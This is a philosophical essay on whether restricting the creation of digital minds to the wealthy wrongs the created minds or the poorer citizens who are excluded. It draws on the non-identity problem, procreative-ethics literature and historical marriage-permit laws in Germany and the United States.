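A design file is easier to preserve than an embryo, and anyone with a copy can run it. If many citizens liked Ada's design, Rosa might have used her permit to run it. Would the mind she created have been Ada?

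One reason to think so is that the file corresponds to the egg and sperm. Parfit describes the Origin View, on which you could not have grown from any pair of cells except the pair you grew from. He points out that identical twins grow from the same pair, so growing from a particular pair isn't enough to make someone a particular person. The same is true of files. If Victor and Rosa both ran the file on the same afternoon, there would be two minds, and one might be cheerful while the other was miserable, so they couldn't both be Ada. But if only Rosa had run it, we couldn't use the biological argument to show that Ada would not have existed.

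Shulman and Bostrom remark in a footnote that it may be unclear whether an exact copy of a mind is a new person or another instantiation of the same one. If it is another instantiation, Victor creates only one person by running one design a hundred times, and she would also have existed under equal permits, running once. If each run instead creates a new person, Rosa's mind would have been something like Ada's twin, and the non-identity problem remains.

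Wolf, in *Do Future Persons Presently Have Alternate Possible Identities?*, thinks philosophers have drawn these distinctions too finely. He argues that our criteria for who someone would have been in other circumstances are vague, and that the same child could have been born healthy or with a genetic impairment. On his view, the non-identity problem doesn't arise. A mind from Ada's own file would surely pass such a generous test, and perhaps a mind from a slightly different file would too.

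Suppose, then, that Ada would have existed either way. She can now make the ordinary comparative complaint that her life would have gone better with Rosa, but the comparison may favour Victor. Ada has 100 units in both cases. Victor has 2,000 left and Rosa has 50, so Victor is better placed to help if Ada gets into trouble, although Rosa has more time for her.

Velleman, in *Persons in Prospect*, doubts that even this comparison would show a harm. He imagines that we fail to ban nuclear weapons, which then kill billions of people in 2150. Most of the victims would have been born even if we had banned the weapons, yet he denies that our failure harms them, at least in the way that matters. His argument starts from a story of Parfit's in which a machine builds a replica of a man on Mars and leaves the original on Earth, about to die. The two men share a past, but neither can inherit the other's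 later experiences, so neither can think of the other as "me". The life Ada has with Victor and the life she might have had with Rosa would be cut off from each other in the same way.

Velleman's denial is hard to believe, because when we say that a war harmed someone, we compare the life she had with the life she would have had, and we don't require her to be able to remember both. But even if he is right, Ada would still have some protection, since the birthright he defends involves no comparison.

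Digital creation also weakens one reply that works for some human children. Melinda Roberts points out that conception is a lottery, so just before the couple signs the slave contract, this particular child is very unlikely to result, whatever they do. She argues that it is a mistake to credit the contract with his existence. If he did come to exist without it, he would be free, so the contract is worse for him. Victor, however, chooses a file and gets the mind it describes. If he would never have run Ada's file under any other arrangement, Roberts's argument does not help her.

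### Loyalty by design

Now suppose Victor edits the file before he runs it, so that Ada is devoted to him, grateful to exist and unwilling to question him. She works for him gladly and her life is pleasant. Victor can defend himself with Parfit's argument. He can say that the unedited file would have produced somebody else, and that he would never have run it, so Ada could only have her good life with the loyalty built in.

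The weak point is the claim that "he would never have run it". The girl could not have given this particular son a better start, but Victor had the unedited file and could have run it for the same 100 units. If the edit was small enough that the unedited mind would still have been Ada, as Wolf's view may allow, Victor could have given her the same life without the devotion, and only his unwillingness prevented it. We would not think well of a man who rescued a drowning swimmer only after she promised to serve him for life, even though she is much better off than if he had walked past. Ada's position is in one way worse, because the swimmer could have refused.

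Someone who thinks any edit produces a different mind will say this comparison fails, because Ada was never in the water. Ada would then need a complaint that doesn't depend on comparison, such as Velleman's.

Bradley and Saad (2025) discuss a similar defence in *AI Alignment Versus AI Ethical Treatment*. They imagine a company, OpenMind, that builds Emma, a copy of a human brain, and erases or alters her thoughts and goals whenever they conflict with its plans. They list ten ways in which this could wrong her, including brainwashing, deception and the act of creating her at all. OpenMind might reply that Emma's life is good for her on balance, and that the only realistic alternative was not to create her. Bradley and Saad answer with an example from the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel, who says that he could not justify punching a colleague by pointing out that he once supported her pay rise.

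That doesn't quite answer Victor. The colleague could have had the pay rise without the punch, but Victor claims that Ada could not have had her life without her loyalty. Schwitzgebel's point works only if we add that Victor himself made her life depend on her loyalty.

Whether a maker wrongs a mind by shaping its values depends partly on when the shaping happens. Steve Petersen imagines a "Person-o-matic", a machine that produces people at the press of a button, and argues that it would be permissible to use it to make people who want above all to serve us. Bradley and Saad doubt that this argument would excuse OpenMind, because nobody could give Emma her values from the beginning. The company has to instil them through long training, and for much of that time Emma already exists and has beliefs, which the company deletes. The non-identity problem can excuse only what a maker does before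 there is a mind. After that, the maker is changing someone who exists, and she has the same complaint you would have if somebody rewrote your opinions while you slept.

There may be no sharp line between the two. Emma is at first so incoherent that it would be a stretch to say she has beliefs or desires. She then resembles someone dreaming, and only later thinks clearly. If makers train digital minds this way, Victor's defence weakens as training goes on.

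### Does her approval count?

Shulman and Bostrom ask whether it would be permissible to engineer minds that reliably support certain rights and privileges for humans. Many people would object if parents made comparable changes to their children's genes, but Shulman and Bostrom see two differences. Parents can leave a child's natural genes alone, whereas a programmer may have to give a mind some preferences, and might as well choose ones with good consequences. An engineered child might also have conflicting inclinations that would leave her feeling guilty or thwarted, whereas a designer might be able to give a digital mind preferences that are in harmony.

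Victor had to choose something because there was no default, but that doesn't mean he may choose whatever suits him. If Ada prefers to respect the rights of everyone who was there before her, she could defend that preference to a stranger, whereas devotion to Victor benefits Victor. Inner harmony doesn't settle much either, since a mind can be at peace with an arrangement that exploits it.

Bostrom and Shulman say in their later paper that designing an AI to have specific motivations is not generally wrong, and that an AI capable of judging its own creation should be likely to approve of it. They also warn that consent does not reliably protect AIs, particularly when somebody has engineered it, and that we should avoid making a miserable mind even if it would approve. Ada approves of being created, and in Parfit's discussion of rights this might count as a waiver, because it is odd to insist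 on a right when its holder is glad that somebody violated it. But Victor wrote that approval into the file, so in effect he consented on Ada's behalf.

Schwitzgebel and Mara Garza describe a harder case, a conscious spacecraft called Sun Probe whose makers design it to want to fly into the sun and send back data. When Sun Probe learns how it came to have this desire, it joyfully affirms it. They argue that if the mission were trivial, Sun Probe would lack self-respect, and its makers would have done wrong. Bradley and Saad add that making willing servants may be objectionable if the servants have no chance to reflect on their values and change them.

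This suggests a way to tell acceptable loyalty from unacceptable loyalty. Most children begin by adoring their parents, and many later decide that their parents made serious mistakes. Parfit thought that if he were the girl's son, he could accept that it would have been better if she had waited. If Ada can come to think something like this about Victor, he has given her little more than a strong first impression of him. If he has made the thought impossible for her, he has wronged her, because he has used his control over what she is to prevent her from criticizing him. Some philosophers surveyed in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy trace the wrong to an agent's motives. They would object even if Ada could criticize Victor, because he made her for his own use.

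Anyone who keeps premise 4 and thinks that an edited file makes a different mind has to deny this. On that view, the Ada who can never criticise Victor has no more to complain about than the Ada he left alone.

### Victor's act and the legislature's rule

Rosa could edit a file too. Under equal permits she might make a mind that adored her, and it would have the same complaint against her that Ada has against Victor. Neither rule forbids this, so the wrong lies in what the makers do. A wealth test would share the blame if it made such acts more common or more harmful. It may do so, because a rich maker has more property for devoted servants to look after and can repeat the edit a hundred times. But a thousand permit holders could also make a thousand adoring minds, and there are no digital minds yet from which to learn which is likelier. (What such minds might do at an election is a complaint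 for other voters, not for Ada.)

The endowment of 100 units was supposed to protect Ada by letting her pay for her computing without working for Victor, so that she could leave. But a devoted mind will not want to leave, and if Victor asks for the money back, she may give it to him. If all hundred minds do this, he has his original 12,000 units again and can endow another hundred. After a few rounds he has several hundred minds with no money, and the public may have to support them.

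A mind could also give its endowment to Rosa, making her 100 units richer. But she has used her permit, so she couldn't spend the money on making another mind. Under the wealth test, every returned endowment pays for a new mind who can return it again, so a maker who wants many minds has a strong reason to make them generous to himself.

Ada can therefore complain to the legislature as well as to Victor. It required an endowment so that she would have what she needs, then let her maker design her to give it away. The legislature could reply that Victor wouldn't have made her under a stricter rule. This is the non-identity argument again, and whether it answers her depends on whether she had a right to a secure start or only an interest in being better off than she would otherwise have been. Even if she had that right, her objection is to a loophole in the endowment requirement. If the legislature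 closed the loophole, the fact that Rosa could not afford to create anyone would not give Ada an objection to the wealth test.

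## Are the people shut out of creating wronged?

The 990 poorer citizens exist whichever rule the legislature chooses, so the puzzles about existence don't affect their complaints. Rosa, who has 50 units and would like to make a mind, can compare her position under the wealth test with her position under equal permits and say that she would rather have a permit. But a person can prefer a different rule without being wronged by the one she has. Her complaint needs an argument, such as this one:

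1. People have a weighty interest in creating digital minds.
2. The wealth test stops some people from creating them because those people lack money.
3. Their lack of money does not justify stopping them.
4. Therefore, the wealth test wrongs them.

Defenders of the test won't dispute what it does, so they have to argue either that the interest isn't weighty or that Rosa's lack of money is a good enough reason to stop her.

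### Children and Ferraris

The legal scholar John Robertson defended a presumption in favour of reproductive freedom. He argued that because having children matters so much, people may have them unless someone gives a weighty enough reason against it. Meijers (2020), in *The Value in Procreation*, thinks it plausible that those who would limit freedom bear the burden of proof, but points out that the presumption doesn't explain why having children matters. Until we know that, we can't tell which reasons are weighty enough.

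Perhaps creating a new mind matters no more than other expensive things people want to do. Meijers calls this the "no special status claim". On this view, someone who can't have a child without imposing costs on others is in the same position as someone who can't afford to go mountaineering or sail a catamaran.

Meijers rejects this view, but he concedes part of it. Cécile Fabre has suggested that the right to reproduce might be a basic liberty, which a liberal state may not trade away for greater wealth. Meijers replies that basic liberties protect our ability to form and pursue plans for our lives. Freedom of speech does this for everyone, whatever their plans. Being unable to have children rules out only plans that involve children, just as being unable to own a Ferrari rules out only plans that involve a Ferrari. Justice, he argues, does not entitle us to everything our plans require.

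A state that limited births might still violate basic liberties, because it would have to interfere with people's bodies. Meijers says this shows only that the enforcement is wrong. Rosa can't use this argument anyway, because the state could stop her from making a mind without touching her, though it might have to inspect her computer, which is intrusive. Much of the horror people feel at limits on reproduction comes from the history of forced sterilisation, and that part doesn't carry over to digital minds.

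### What having children gives people

Meijers argues that procreation deserves some protection because it gives people access to other important goods. Some of these goods benefit everyone. When today's workers are old, younger people will have to staff the hospitals and pay for pensions. Many of our projects would also lose their point if nobody came after us, as the characters in P. D. James's novel *The Children of Men* discover when humanity becomes infertile. So everyone has an interest in there being enough children.

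That doesn't settle who should have them. Meijers compares giving ten permits each to a few families with spreading the permits evenly. Even if a lottery gives everybody an equal chance either way, he prefers to spread them, because more people get to be parents and because families carry on different traditions, so more families means more variety. The wealth test is harsher on Rosa than the ten-permit lottery, because it gives her no chance of a permit.

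Parents also benefit from raising children. The philosophers Harry Brighouse and Adam Swift think raising a child is unlike any other relationship because the child did not choose it, the parent must make decisions for the child's good and can't avoid shaping the child's values, and the child loves the parent spontaneously and unconditionally. Meijers thinks parenthood matters even if people could get the same benefits elsewhere. He compares it to a good job, which can give a person self-respect, responsibility and something meaningful to do. He quotes Richard Arneson's remark that for people with poor job prospects, raising children may be the only creative and meaningful work they can get. If so, a wealth test for human parents would do the most harm to people with the fewest alternatives.

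But raising a child is different from creating one. Meijers imagines a world where babies come from factories. In that world, we would have good reason to share them out among willing and competent parents, but no reason to let each parent order a new one. In reality, people usually have to create a child to raise one, and for Meijers this is the main source of an individual right to procreate. The right holds only if somebody intends to raise the child. It is much stronger for a first child than for later ones, because the first is enough to make someone a parent.

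### Minds that need no upbringing

Digital minds would come from something like Meijers's factory. If Ada starts life as a competent adult, nobody has to make decisions for her or teach her anything. Her maker shapes her values, but he does it in a file before she exists, and any love she feels for him at the start is love he put there or left in. Hardly any of what Brighouse and Swift value in parenthood is available to him, so the interest in parenting gives Rosa little claim to make a mind like Ada.

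Some digital minds may need raising. Rosa has a real interest in raising one, and far more time to give it than Victor has for each of his hundred. But this is a reason for Victor to let her raise one of his, which the wealth test allows. Meijers similarly says that the case for a right to procreate would be weaker if adoption were much easier. Human parents may usually refuse to let anyone else raise their children, and if makers did the same with their minds, Rosa's claim would regain some strength.

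Many people also want to leave something of themselves behind. Meijers warns against taking this literally, since a child is a separate person and not a continuation of her parents. But he accepts that contributing to a life that will outlast your own is valuable, and that parenthood opens this to unusually many people, since few can leave behind work like Verdi's or Marie Curie's. He doubts that passing on genes is enough. Rousseau abandoned all five of his children as foundlings, and surely left more of himself in his books.

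A digital mind could inherit much more than genes. Rosa might want to make one that speaks her grandmother's dying language and knows all her grandmother's songs. That seems a better reason to create a mind than most people would have. But Brighouse and Swift think parents may share their enthusiasms with a child only out of commitment to the child, not to keep the enthusiasm alive. A mind made to preserve a language risks being a means to Rosa's project, as Ada was a means to Victor's comfort. Rosa can avoid this by leaving the mind free to lose interest in the songs, but then she can't be sure they will survive.

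The interest in creating minds that are grown up from the start is weaker than the interest in having a child, but more serious than the interest in owning a Ferrari. Some of the 990 would create minds merely out of curiosity, and Meijers says his arguments do not protect that motive.

A weak interest can still support a complaint if the reason for overriding it is bad. Nobody has a strong interest in sitting on one particular park bench, but poor people could rightly object if the council barred them from it for being poor. So whether Rosa has a complaint depends heavily on the reason for stopping her.

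### Sixty units

The obvious reason is that creators should pay the costs they cause. Eric Rakowski has defended a version of this principle for human parents, as have Paula Casal and Andrew Williams in a joint paper. Olsaretti's *Egalitarian Justice, Population Size and Parents' Responsibility for the Costs of Children* explains it with an example in which two people start with 30 units each and one of them has a child.

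| | Non-parent | Parent | Child |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the child | 30 | 30 | |
| Everyone shares the cost | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| The parent pays the cost | 30 | 0 | 30 |

Suppose two people have 30 units each and one of them has a child. If everyone shares the cost and the child later has a child too, each of the four will have 15, so the non-parent will have lost half of what he had because of other people's decisions. Hillel Steiner and Peter Vallentyne argue that this is unfair. If the parent had spent 20 units on himself, he could not then demand an equal share of the remaining 40, because a right to an equal share at the start isn't a right to have it topped up. They see no reason to treat him differently because he had a child instead. Olsaretti explains that when resources are scarce, the principle implies that people who cannot cover the costs of a child should not have one.

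Casal and Williams concede that a state might have to exempt irresponsible parents from extra taxes to protect their children. An endowment requirement avoids this problem because the state collects the money before any child exists who could suffer from the loss.

But the principle protects people only from net losses. If Rosa's mind finds work and pays more in taxes than it costs, nobody is worse off for its existence. Vallentyne (2002), in *Equality and the Duties of Procreators*, argues that procreators' only special duty to their offspring is to ensure that the offspring's lives are likely to be worth living, and that their only special duty to other people is to ensure that the offspring don't violate those people's rights or disturb what equality requires for them. On this account, if Rosa's mind could earn a decent living, she doesn't seem to owe anyone a deposit. Requiring a deposit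 from every creator makes sense only if we expect many new minds to be unable to support themselves, for instance because copying has driven wages down.

If wages do fall, the rich are also responsible. In *On Liberty*, John Stuart Mill defended laws that forbid people to marry unless they can show that they have the means to support a family. He argued that in an overpopulated country, extra children compete for work and so reduce the pay of everyone who lives by their labour. But a mind with 100 units in the bank competes for work too. Victor's hundred minds would do more to lower Rosa's wages than her single mind would do to lower anyone's, and his deposits don't compensate her. *Public goods and procreation* (Anomaly 2014) quotes Allen Buchanan and his co-authors, who hold that the more the costs of children fall on other people, the stronger those people's claim to have some say. On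 that principle, Rosa should have a say in what Victor does.

Olsaretti thinks the argument for making parents pay fails, and in a separate paper, *Children as Public Goods?*, she argues that non-parents should pay some of the costs. Hodgson (2025), in *Parental justice*, summarises her reasoning. Welfare states are set up so that everyone benefits from the next generation's work, including people without children, because other people's children will one day pay for their pensions and care. It is unfair to take the benefits of a cooperative scheme without doing your share.

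Casal and Williams object that fairness requires non-parents to share the costs of children only if parents take on those costs for other people's benefit, and most parents have children for their own fulfilment. Shields (2025) argues that even if children are public goods, that limits the total costs non-parents should share. But Arneson (2014), in *What Do We Owe to Poor Families?*, suggests that people who have a child may be helping to fulfil a duty that falls on their whole generation, even when the child leaves everyone else worse off.

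Olsaretti's argument is weaker for digital minds. A society that can copy workers is unlikely to run short of them to fund its pensions, so it would need only a limited number of new minds, and fairness would not require anyone to pay for more. Even if the society needs a thousand, the argument shows only that everybody should share the cost of making them, not that Rosa should be the one to make any.

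Under the equal-permit rule, every citizen is a creator, so no childless people pay for somebody else's child. The levy takes money from the rich on behalf of the poor. To justify or object to it, we need a view about who should have had the money.

### Where the money came from

In Olsaretti's example, both people start with 30 units. If one had started with 55 and the other with 5, Steiner and Vallentyne could not tell the poorer one that he had received his fair share and chosen to spend it on a child. Philosophers who want parents to pay generally assume that the initial distribution of wealth was just. Olsaretti says explicitly that the principle applies to people who choose freely and are not victims of some other injustice.

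The 1,000 citizens own 169,500 units between them. If they had equal shares, each would have 169.5, enough to endow one mind at 100 units but not two. The same endowment requirement would then exclude no one, and if every citizen made a mind, there would be 1,000 new minds with one maker each, as under the equal-permit rule. So the wealth test excludes the 990 only because the citizens' wealth is unequal, and we need to know how it became unequal.

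Suppose they all started with 169.5 units, and each of the 990 spent 119.5 on holidays at resorts the ten had built. Each of the 990 now has 50 units and, if we ignore the cost of running the resorts, each of the ten has 12,000. A defender of the wealth test can tell Rosa that she once had enough to create a mind and chose to spend it on something else. The defender can't say this if she was born with 50 units and Victor with 12,000.

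Most real societies are closer to the second story. Thoma (2012) discusses luck egalitarianism, the view that people should be equally well off unless they are responsible for the choices that made them unequal. This view seems to imply that children are owed equal prospects and that their parents should pay to provide them. Thoma argues that requiring both would be too demanding given existing injustices.

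Hodgson objects to this approach because he thinks we can't work out what parents owe just by asking whether they chose to have children. He draws on T. M. Scanlon's distinction between being responsible for an action, so that people can praise or blame you for it, and being responsible for a cost. If you fall into a coma and your neighbour has to hire a taxi to take your child to school, she can't blame you, but she can reasonably ask you to pay the fare. Conversely, someone who deliberately makes a poor choice in terrible conditions may not have to bear all the costs, if others could easily have given her better options. Hodgson would ask instead how a just society would define the rights and duties that go with being a parent.

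Even if Rosa's poverty is unjust, that doesn't entitle her to make a mind and leave it with nothing. The mind would need money just as much as she does, and it would have done nothing to deserve its poverty. Her complaint would be against the people who have too much, or the state that lets them keep it, and letting people create minds without restriction would not remedy the injustice.

A defender might then say that her complaint is about poverty in general. If it is wrong that she has too little money to create a mind, it is also wrong that she has too little to buy a boat. But the equal-permit rule doesn't make her richer. Under both rules, she ends up with 50 units and Victor with 2,000. If she has a complaint against the wealth test in particular, it must be that she doesn't get to be a creator.

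### Licences

States often keep people out of roles for good reasons. In *Licensing Parents*, LaFollette (1980) argues that the state should require a licence to raise children. He says we license an activity when it can harm other people, doing it safely takes competence, and we have a moderately reliable test for that competence. That is why drivers and surgeons need licences. Raising children meets all three conditions, and he cites an estimate that parents physically abuse or neglect more than half a million children every year.

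LaFollette does not think licensing parents violates anybody's rights. He argues that a person has a right to drive only if she is competent, and in the same way has a right to raise children only if she will not abuse or neglect them and will provide for their basic needs. He would exclude only very bad parents and let those who fail try again. He also points out that we already investigate people who want to adopt. Jenkins objects in *Licensing Parents* that LaFollette's criteria would also require licences for skiing and for cooking dinner for friends. That is a good objection to the criteria, but Jenkins still thinks the state may sometimes act before a parent does serious harm.

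An endowment requirement looks at first like another licence. LaFollette's conditions include providing for basic needs, which someone with no money can't do. Many countries also require drivers to buy insurance. Some people have to give up driving because they can't afford it, but few of them think the law insults them.

However, Rosa's poverty differs from a driver's incompetence because other people can make up for a lack of money. The state can protect people from a bad driver only by keeping her off the road until she improves, but 100 units from anybody would pay for a mind's computing just as well as 100 units from Rosa. Her poverty makes the mind she creates unsafe only if everyone else has decided not to pay. LaFollette's test would also stop Victor if he were cruel, whereas the wealth test would still let him make a hundred minds.

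LaFollette accepts that licensing tests make mistakes, but he says that we should stop using one that is sufficiently faulty. The wealth test excludes 99% of the citizens, most of whom would presumably have treated a mind well, so it is absurd as a test of fitness to create. Its defenders would do better to compare it with car insurance. They could say that the money is there to protect the mind, and that the law would require it of Rosa whatever she was like.

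This defence is much better. It explains why someone must pay the 100 units, but not why the person who pays should get the right to create.

### A first mind or a hundredth

Under equal permits, the ten would each create 99 fewer minds, and every other citizen would create one. The choice is therefore between letting 990 people each create their first mind and letting the ten create 990 more after their first.

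Meijers's argument about human children supports equal permits. Only a first child makes someone a parent, so the interest in having one deserves much more protection than the interest in having a second. The difference between a first mind and later ones is smaller if the minds need no upbringing, because then Victor never becomes a parent in the relevant sense, however many he makes. But it probably doesn't disappear, since someone who has already made 99 minds has had most of the benefit of making one, whether that is company or the satisfaction of leaving something behind.

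Victor can reply that he also loses money, since the levy makes him pay 10,000 units, of which 100 endow his own mind and 9,900 endow other people's. If his wealth is justly his, he may ask why he should pay for other people's ambitions. Ronald Dworkin thought that a just society should compensate people for expensive preferences only if they would rather not have them, and Rosa is happy to have hers. G. A. Cohen disagreed, arguing that people can deserve compensation for expensive tastes that they did not choose and could not reasonably be expected to give up, even if they identify with them. Rosa's wish to hear her grandmother's language again might qualify, but someone else's wish to create a mind just to see what happens probably would not.

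So if the ten came by their money fairly, Victor has a strong objection to the levy, and Rosa has at most a modest complaint about the wealth test. If they did not, the levy takes only what they should not have had, and their only remaining claim is an interest in having more minds when others have none. In that case the wealth test wrongs Rosa, because the legislature could have let her create one mind by limiting Victor to ninety-nine instead of a hundred, and it had no good reason not to.

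Although Rosa ends up with the same 50 units under both rules, the justice of the original distribution matters so much because the rules put Victor's money to different uses. Under the wealth test he uses it to create a hundred minds, while under the levy it allows Rosa to create one.

There may also be roles that people should not be able to buy, even with money they came by fairly. Meijers points out that jobs and positions of political power give people access to important goods, so liberal theories of justice regulate access to them with special care. Gregg Strauss argues that parenthood is a political office, because a community that respects its children as equals must ensure that each of them has an adult with a duty to care for them. If creating minds were such an office, it would not be enough for Victor to cover the costs. Officers in the British army used to buy their commissions,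 and the price served partly as a bond, since an officer dismissed in disgrace could lose it. Gladstone's government still had good reason to abolish the practice, which it did by royal warrant in 1871.

Strauss's reason doesn't apply to Ada, who needs no adult to make decisions for her. But her maker still decides what sort of person will join the society, and other citizens will have to live with his decision. That makes creating minds more like holding office than owning a boat, though how much more depends on what the new minds are allowed to do.

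### The citizen who never wanted to create

Tom, another of the 990, thinks it is slightly creepy to make a mind and would not do it even if it were free. The wealth test takes away nothing he would have used, so on the injury hypothesis he seems to have no complaint.

But suppose the law allowed only landowners to stand for mayor. A citizen with no land and no political ambition could still object that the law treats people like him as unfit to govern. On this view, equality is partly a matter of how citizens stand in relation to one another, and a rule can damage it without making anyone poorer. On Healey's account, a person can be wronged without being set back, so Tom could make the same objection to the wealth test.

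The comparison with the mayor is imperfect. A landowner keeps his land when he takes office, and the land only marks him as the right sort of person, whereas the endowment goes to the new mind, which needs it. A good test of whether the law is about the money or the person is whether Rosa could use 100 units offered by a charity. If she could, the law doesn't treat her as unfit. If the money had to be her own, she and Tom would both have reason to feel insulted. Olsaretti assumes that people have a right against interference that aims to make having children prohibitively expensive. An endowment requirement that accepted gifts would make creation prohibitively expensive for many people, but that would not be its aim.

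Even so, the ten may be the only people offering gifts. If Rosa can make a mind only when Victor likes her idea, she has to please him to do something he may do whenever he wants. This familiar kind of inequality would remain even if Victor were generous and the law well intentioned. Meijers suggests in a footnote that letting everyone pass something on to the future might be part of treating one another as equals, but does not develop the idea.

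Tom will never have to ask Victor for anything, so this complaint belongs mainly to Rosa. Tom's objection must be to the power the ten hold over what the society becomes. Lowering the price shows that this is a separate objection. If endowing a mind cost only 10 units, nobody would be shut out. Rosa could make five minds with her savings, and Victor could make 1,200. Rosa would no longer have a complaint about access, but Tom would have at least as much to object to as before.

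## What happened when states made marriage and parenthood depend on means?

Rosa and Victor are imaginary, but governments have stopped real people from starting families because they were poor. Governments usually did this by refusing people permission to marry, since withholding a licence is much easier than preventing a pregnancy.

### Mill's defence

In *On Liberty*, Mill supported laws that made marriage depend on means, although the book argues that society may restrict people only to prevent harm to others. He thought the laws passed that test both because extra children lowered other workers' pay and because the children themselves suffered. He wrote that creating a person without "at least the ordinary chances of a desirable existence" is "a crime against that being".

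Mill does not discuss the fact that this child, like the 14-year-old girl's son, would otherwise never have existed. But his standard of ordinary chances does not compare the child's life with never existing, so he could agree with Velleman that parents can wrong a child without making him worse off. In *Procreation, Harm, and the Constitution* (2010), Dillard offers his own answer to the non-identity problem and argues that a state could use it to begin to justify limits on the right to procreate.

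Mill did not think the laws wronged the couple. He said that whether they were wise depended on local circumstances, but that they did not violate anyone's liberty. Yet a few pages earlier, writing about taxes on alcohol, he says that "every increase of cost is a prohibition" for people who cannot afford the new price. He also wanted the state to make education compulsory and to help poorer families with school fees. So he would have had the state help a poor man educate a child, but would have let it stop him from having one. He does not explain the difference, but an obvious reason is that a schoolchild already exists and needs lessons, whereas a child who is never conceived needs nothing.

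### Permission to marry

In much of central Europe, couples needed permission from the local authorities to marry. *A Two-Tiered Demographic System* (Guinnane and Ogilvie, 2013) describes how this worked in Württemberg, in south-west Germany. A couple had to satisfy their community council that they could support themselves, for instance by inheriting land or becoming a master in a guild. Councils also refused people they considered morally weak. The state formalised these rules after 1800, began to relax them in 1862 and dropped them on 1 January 1871, when it joined the new German Empire. Bavaria had harsher rules and kept them until 1916.

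The legislators had much the same worry as Shulman and Bostrom. According to the demographer John Knodel's *Law, Marriage and Illegitimacy in Nineteenth-Century Germany* (1967), they feared overpopulation and the growing number of poor people, so they allowed marriage only to those whom the community thought morally and financially fit to raise a family. Malthus had similar fears about imprudent marriages in England, but nobody there had the legal power to forbid them.

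Historians disagree about how much difference the rules made. Klaus-Jürgen Matz doubted that they were very effective, because the authorities rejected only about 6% of the applications he studied. The marriages they prevented equalled 0.35% of those they permitted in Stuttgart, but over 9% in some rural districts. Guinnane and Ogilvie reply that these figures leave out couples who never applied because they expected a refusal. The figures may also include couples who were refused at first but succeeded at a second attempt.

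A better method is to look at what happened when the rules ended. Knodel compared German states that had already abandoned the rules with states that kept them until about 1871, and concluded that the rules had reduced marriage and increased births outside it. Guinnane and Ogilvie used church registers to make a similar comparison within three small Württemberg communities. After the repeal, the number of weddings jumped in all three, though less in one. It then fell back to about its earlier level, which suggests that many couples had been waiting. The share of children born outside marriage immediately dropped by about half and stayed lower for the rest of the century.

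Three places with fewer than 2,000 people each are weak evidence about cities, where officials were less strict. Other things also changed at about the same time. Württemberg abolished its guilds in 1864, its people gained the right to move freely within Germany, and a war with France ended in 1871. The registers also have no record of people after they left, and men who couldn't marry often left, while more of the women stayed and remained single. Even so, such a sudden drop is hard to explain unless many unmarried parents had wanted to marry and the law had stopped them.

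### The children who were born anyway

In Württemberg as a whole, about 12% of births in the 1830s and 1840s were outside marriage, rising to 16% in the late 1850s. In Bavaria, between 20% and 25% were in the mid-19th century. Bavaria's harsher rules may not explain the whole difference, and historians have argued about it for decades. But Knodel concluded that the laws were much better at preventing marriages than births.

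Some of these children had parents who lived together as if married and could have legally married elsewhere. Others had mothers who later married, not always to the child's father. Guinnane and Ogilvie report that in communities where up to half of all children died before they were five, those born outside marriage died young even more often. The registers also list them as stillborn about twice as often as other children. Guinnane and Ogilvie think this was probably because unmarried women were poorer and more likely to have to work late in pregnancy.

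We can't blame the law for all of these deaths, because poor couples would still have been poor if they had married. But the system that kept people from marrying often also kept them from practising a trade independently, so it contributed to the poverty it was supposed to stop them from passing on.

Mill expected marriage laws to spare children a bad start, but the laws gave some children a worse one. The non-identity problem is less of a problem for these children's complaint than for the one Mill made on a child's behalf. If a woman was already pregnant when the council refused her permission to marry, her child would have existed whatever the council decided. He could compare his life with the one he would have had if his parents had been allowed to marry, and the council would have had to explain why it chose the worse one for him.

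Adults also complained. In Tyrol and Vorarlberg, which had similar rules, the governor's office dealt with at least 1,692 appeals against refusals of permission to marry between 1860 and 1870. The Church had long refused to help enforce such controls, because canon law does not recognise poverty as a bar to marriage.

### Too poor to marry

A century later, the American state of Wisconsin had a narrower rule. Parents under court order to support a child who did not live with them needed a judge's permission to marry. They had to prove that they had paid what they owed, and that the child was not receiving public assistance and was unlikely to need it later.

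Roger Redhail became a father in high school, and a court ordered him to pay $109 a month in child support. He was unemployed and could not pay. By the end of 1974 he owed more than $3,700. His daughter had received public assistance since she was born, and she would have been on assistance even if he had paid in full. In September 1974, a county clerk refused him a marriage licence. He and the woman he wanted to marry were expecting a baby the following March.

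In *Zablocki v. Redhail* (1978), the U.S. Supreme Court struck down the law by eight votes to one. Justice Thurgood Marshall, writing for five of the eight, held that it violated the constitutional guarantee of equal protection. Marriage was a fundamental right, so a state that seriously interfered with it needed an important reason and a law closely fitted to that reason. Marshall accepted that supporting children was an important enough reason, but found that the law did little to achieve it. Refusing Redhail a licence got his daughter no money, and the state could already take support payments out of a parent's wages or prosecute him. The law did not stop him from taking on other debts, and it would have stopped him from marrying someone who could help him pay. He would owe the expected baby the same support whether or not he married its mother, so the result of preventing the marriage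 was "simply more illegitimate children".

Three other justices agreed with the result but not with all of Marshall's reasoning. Potter Stewart thought the law violated liberty, not equality, and that a state had to stop short of "telling people they may not marry because they are too poor". Lewis Powell would have allowed Wisconsin to refuse licences to parents who could pay and chose not to, but he objected that the law made no exception for parents who had no money. John Paul Stevens pointed out that the law excluded some parents who had paid everything they owed, because their children still needed assistance. Among these parents, he wrote, "the rich may marry and the poor may not".

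William Rehnquist, the only dissenter, thought that a law about family welfare needed only a rational basis. He reasoned that public money for needy children was limited, so the state had a strong interest in getting as much as it could from their parents. He also doubted that Redhail was still too poor to pay. During the case, Redhail married in Illinois, although Wisconsin treated the marriage as void.

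The justices who struck down the law thought it wronged the adult who could not marry. They discussed the children mainly to show that the law did not help them. But Redhail's second child had the kind of complaint I described in the German case, because its mother was already pregnant when the clerk refused the licence.

### The price of an appeal

The U.S. Supreme Court case *M.L.B. v. S.L.J.* (1996) involved a mother whose parental rights to her two children had been permanently ended by a Mississippi court. To appeal, she had to pay the state in advance for preparing the trial record, at an estimated cost of $2,352.36. She didn't have the money, so her appeal was dismissed.

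The Court ruled for her by six votes to three, holding that Mississippi could not make her appeal depend on whether she could pay. Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg acknowledged that earlier decisions had not promised poor people free access to the courts in every civil case. But the American Civil Liberties Union, which brought the case, reported in *Supreme Court Grants Mississippi Mother Right to Appeal Loss of Children* (1996) that Ginsburg called what the mother stood to lose "an interest far more precious than any property right". Justice Clarence Thomas, in the main dissent, argued that the Constitution did not require the state to offer an appeal, and that the majority would find it hard not to extend its reasoning to other civil cases.

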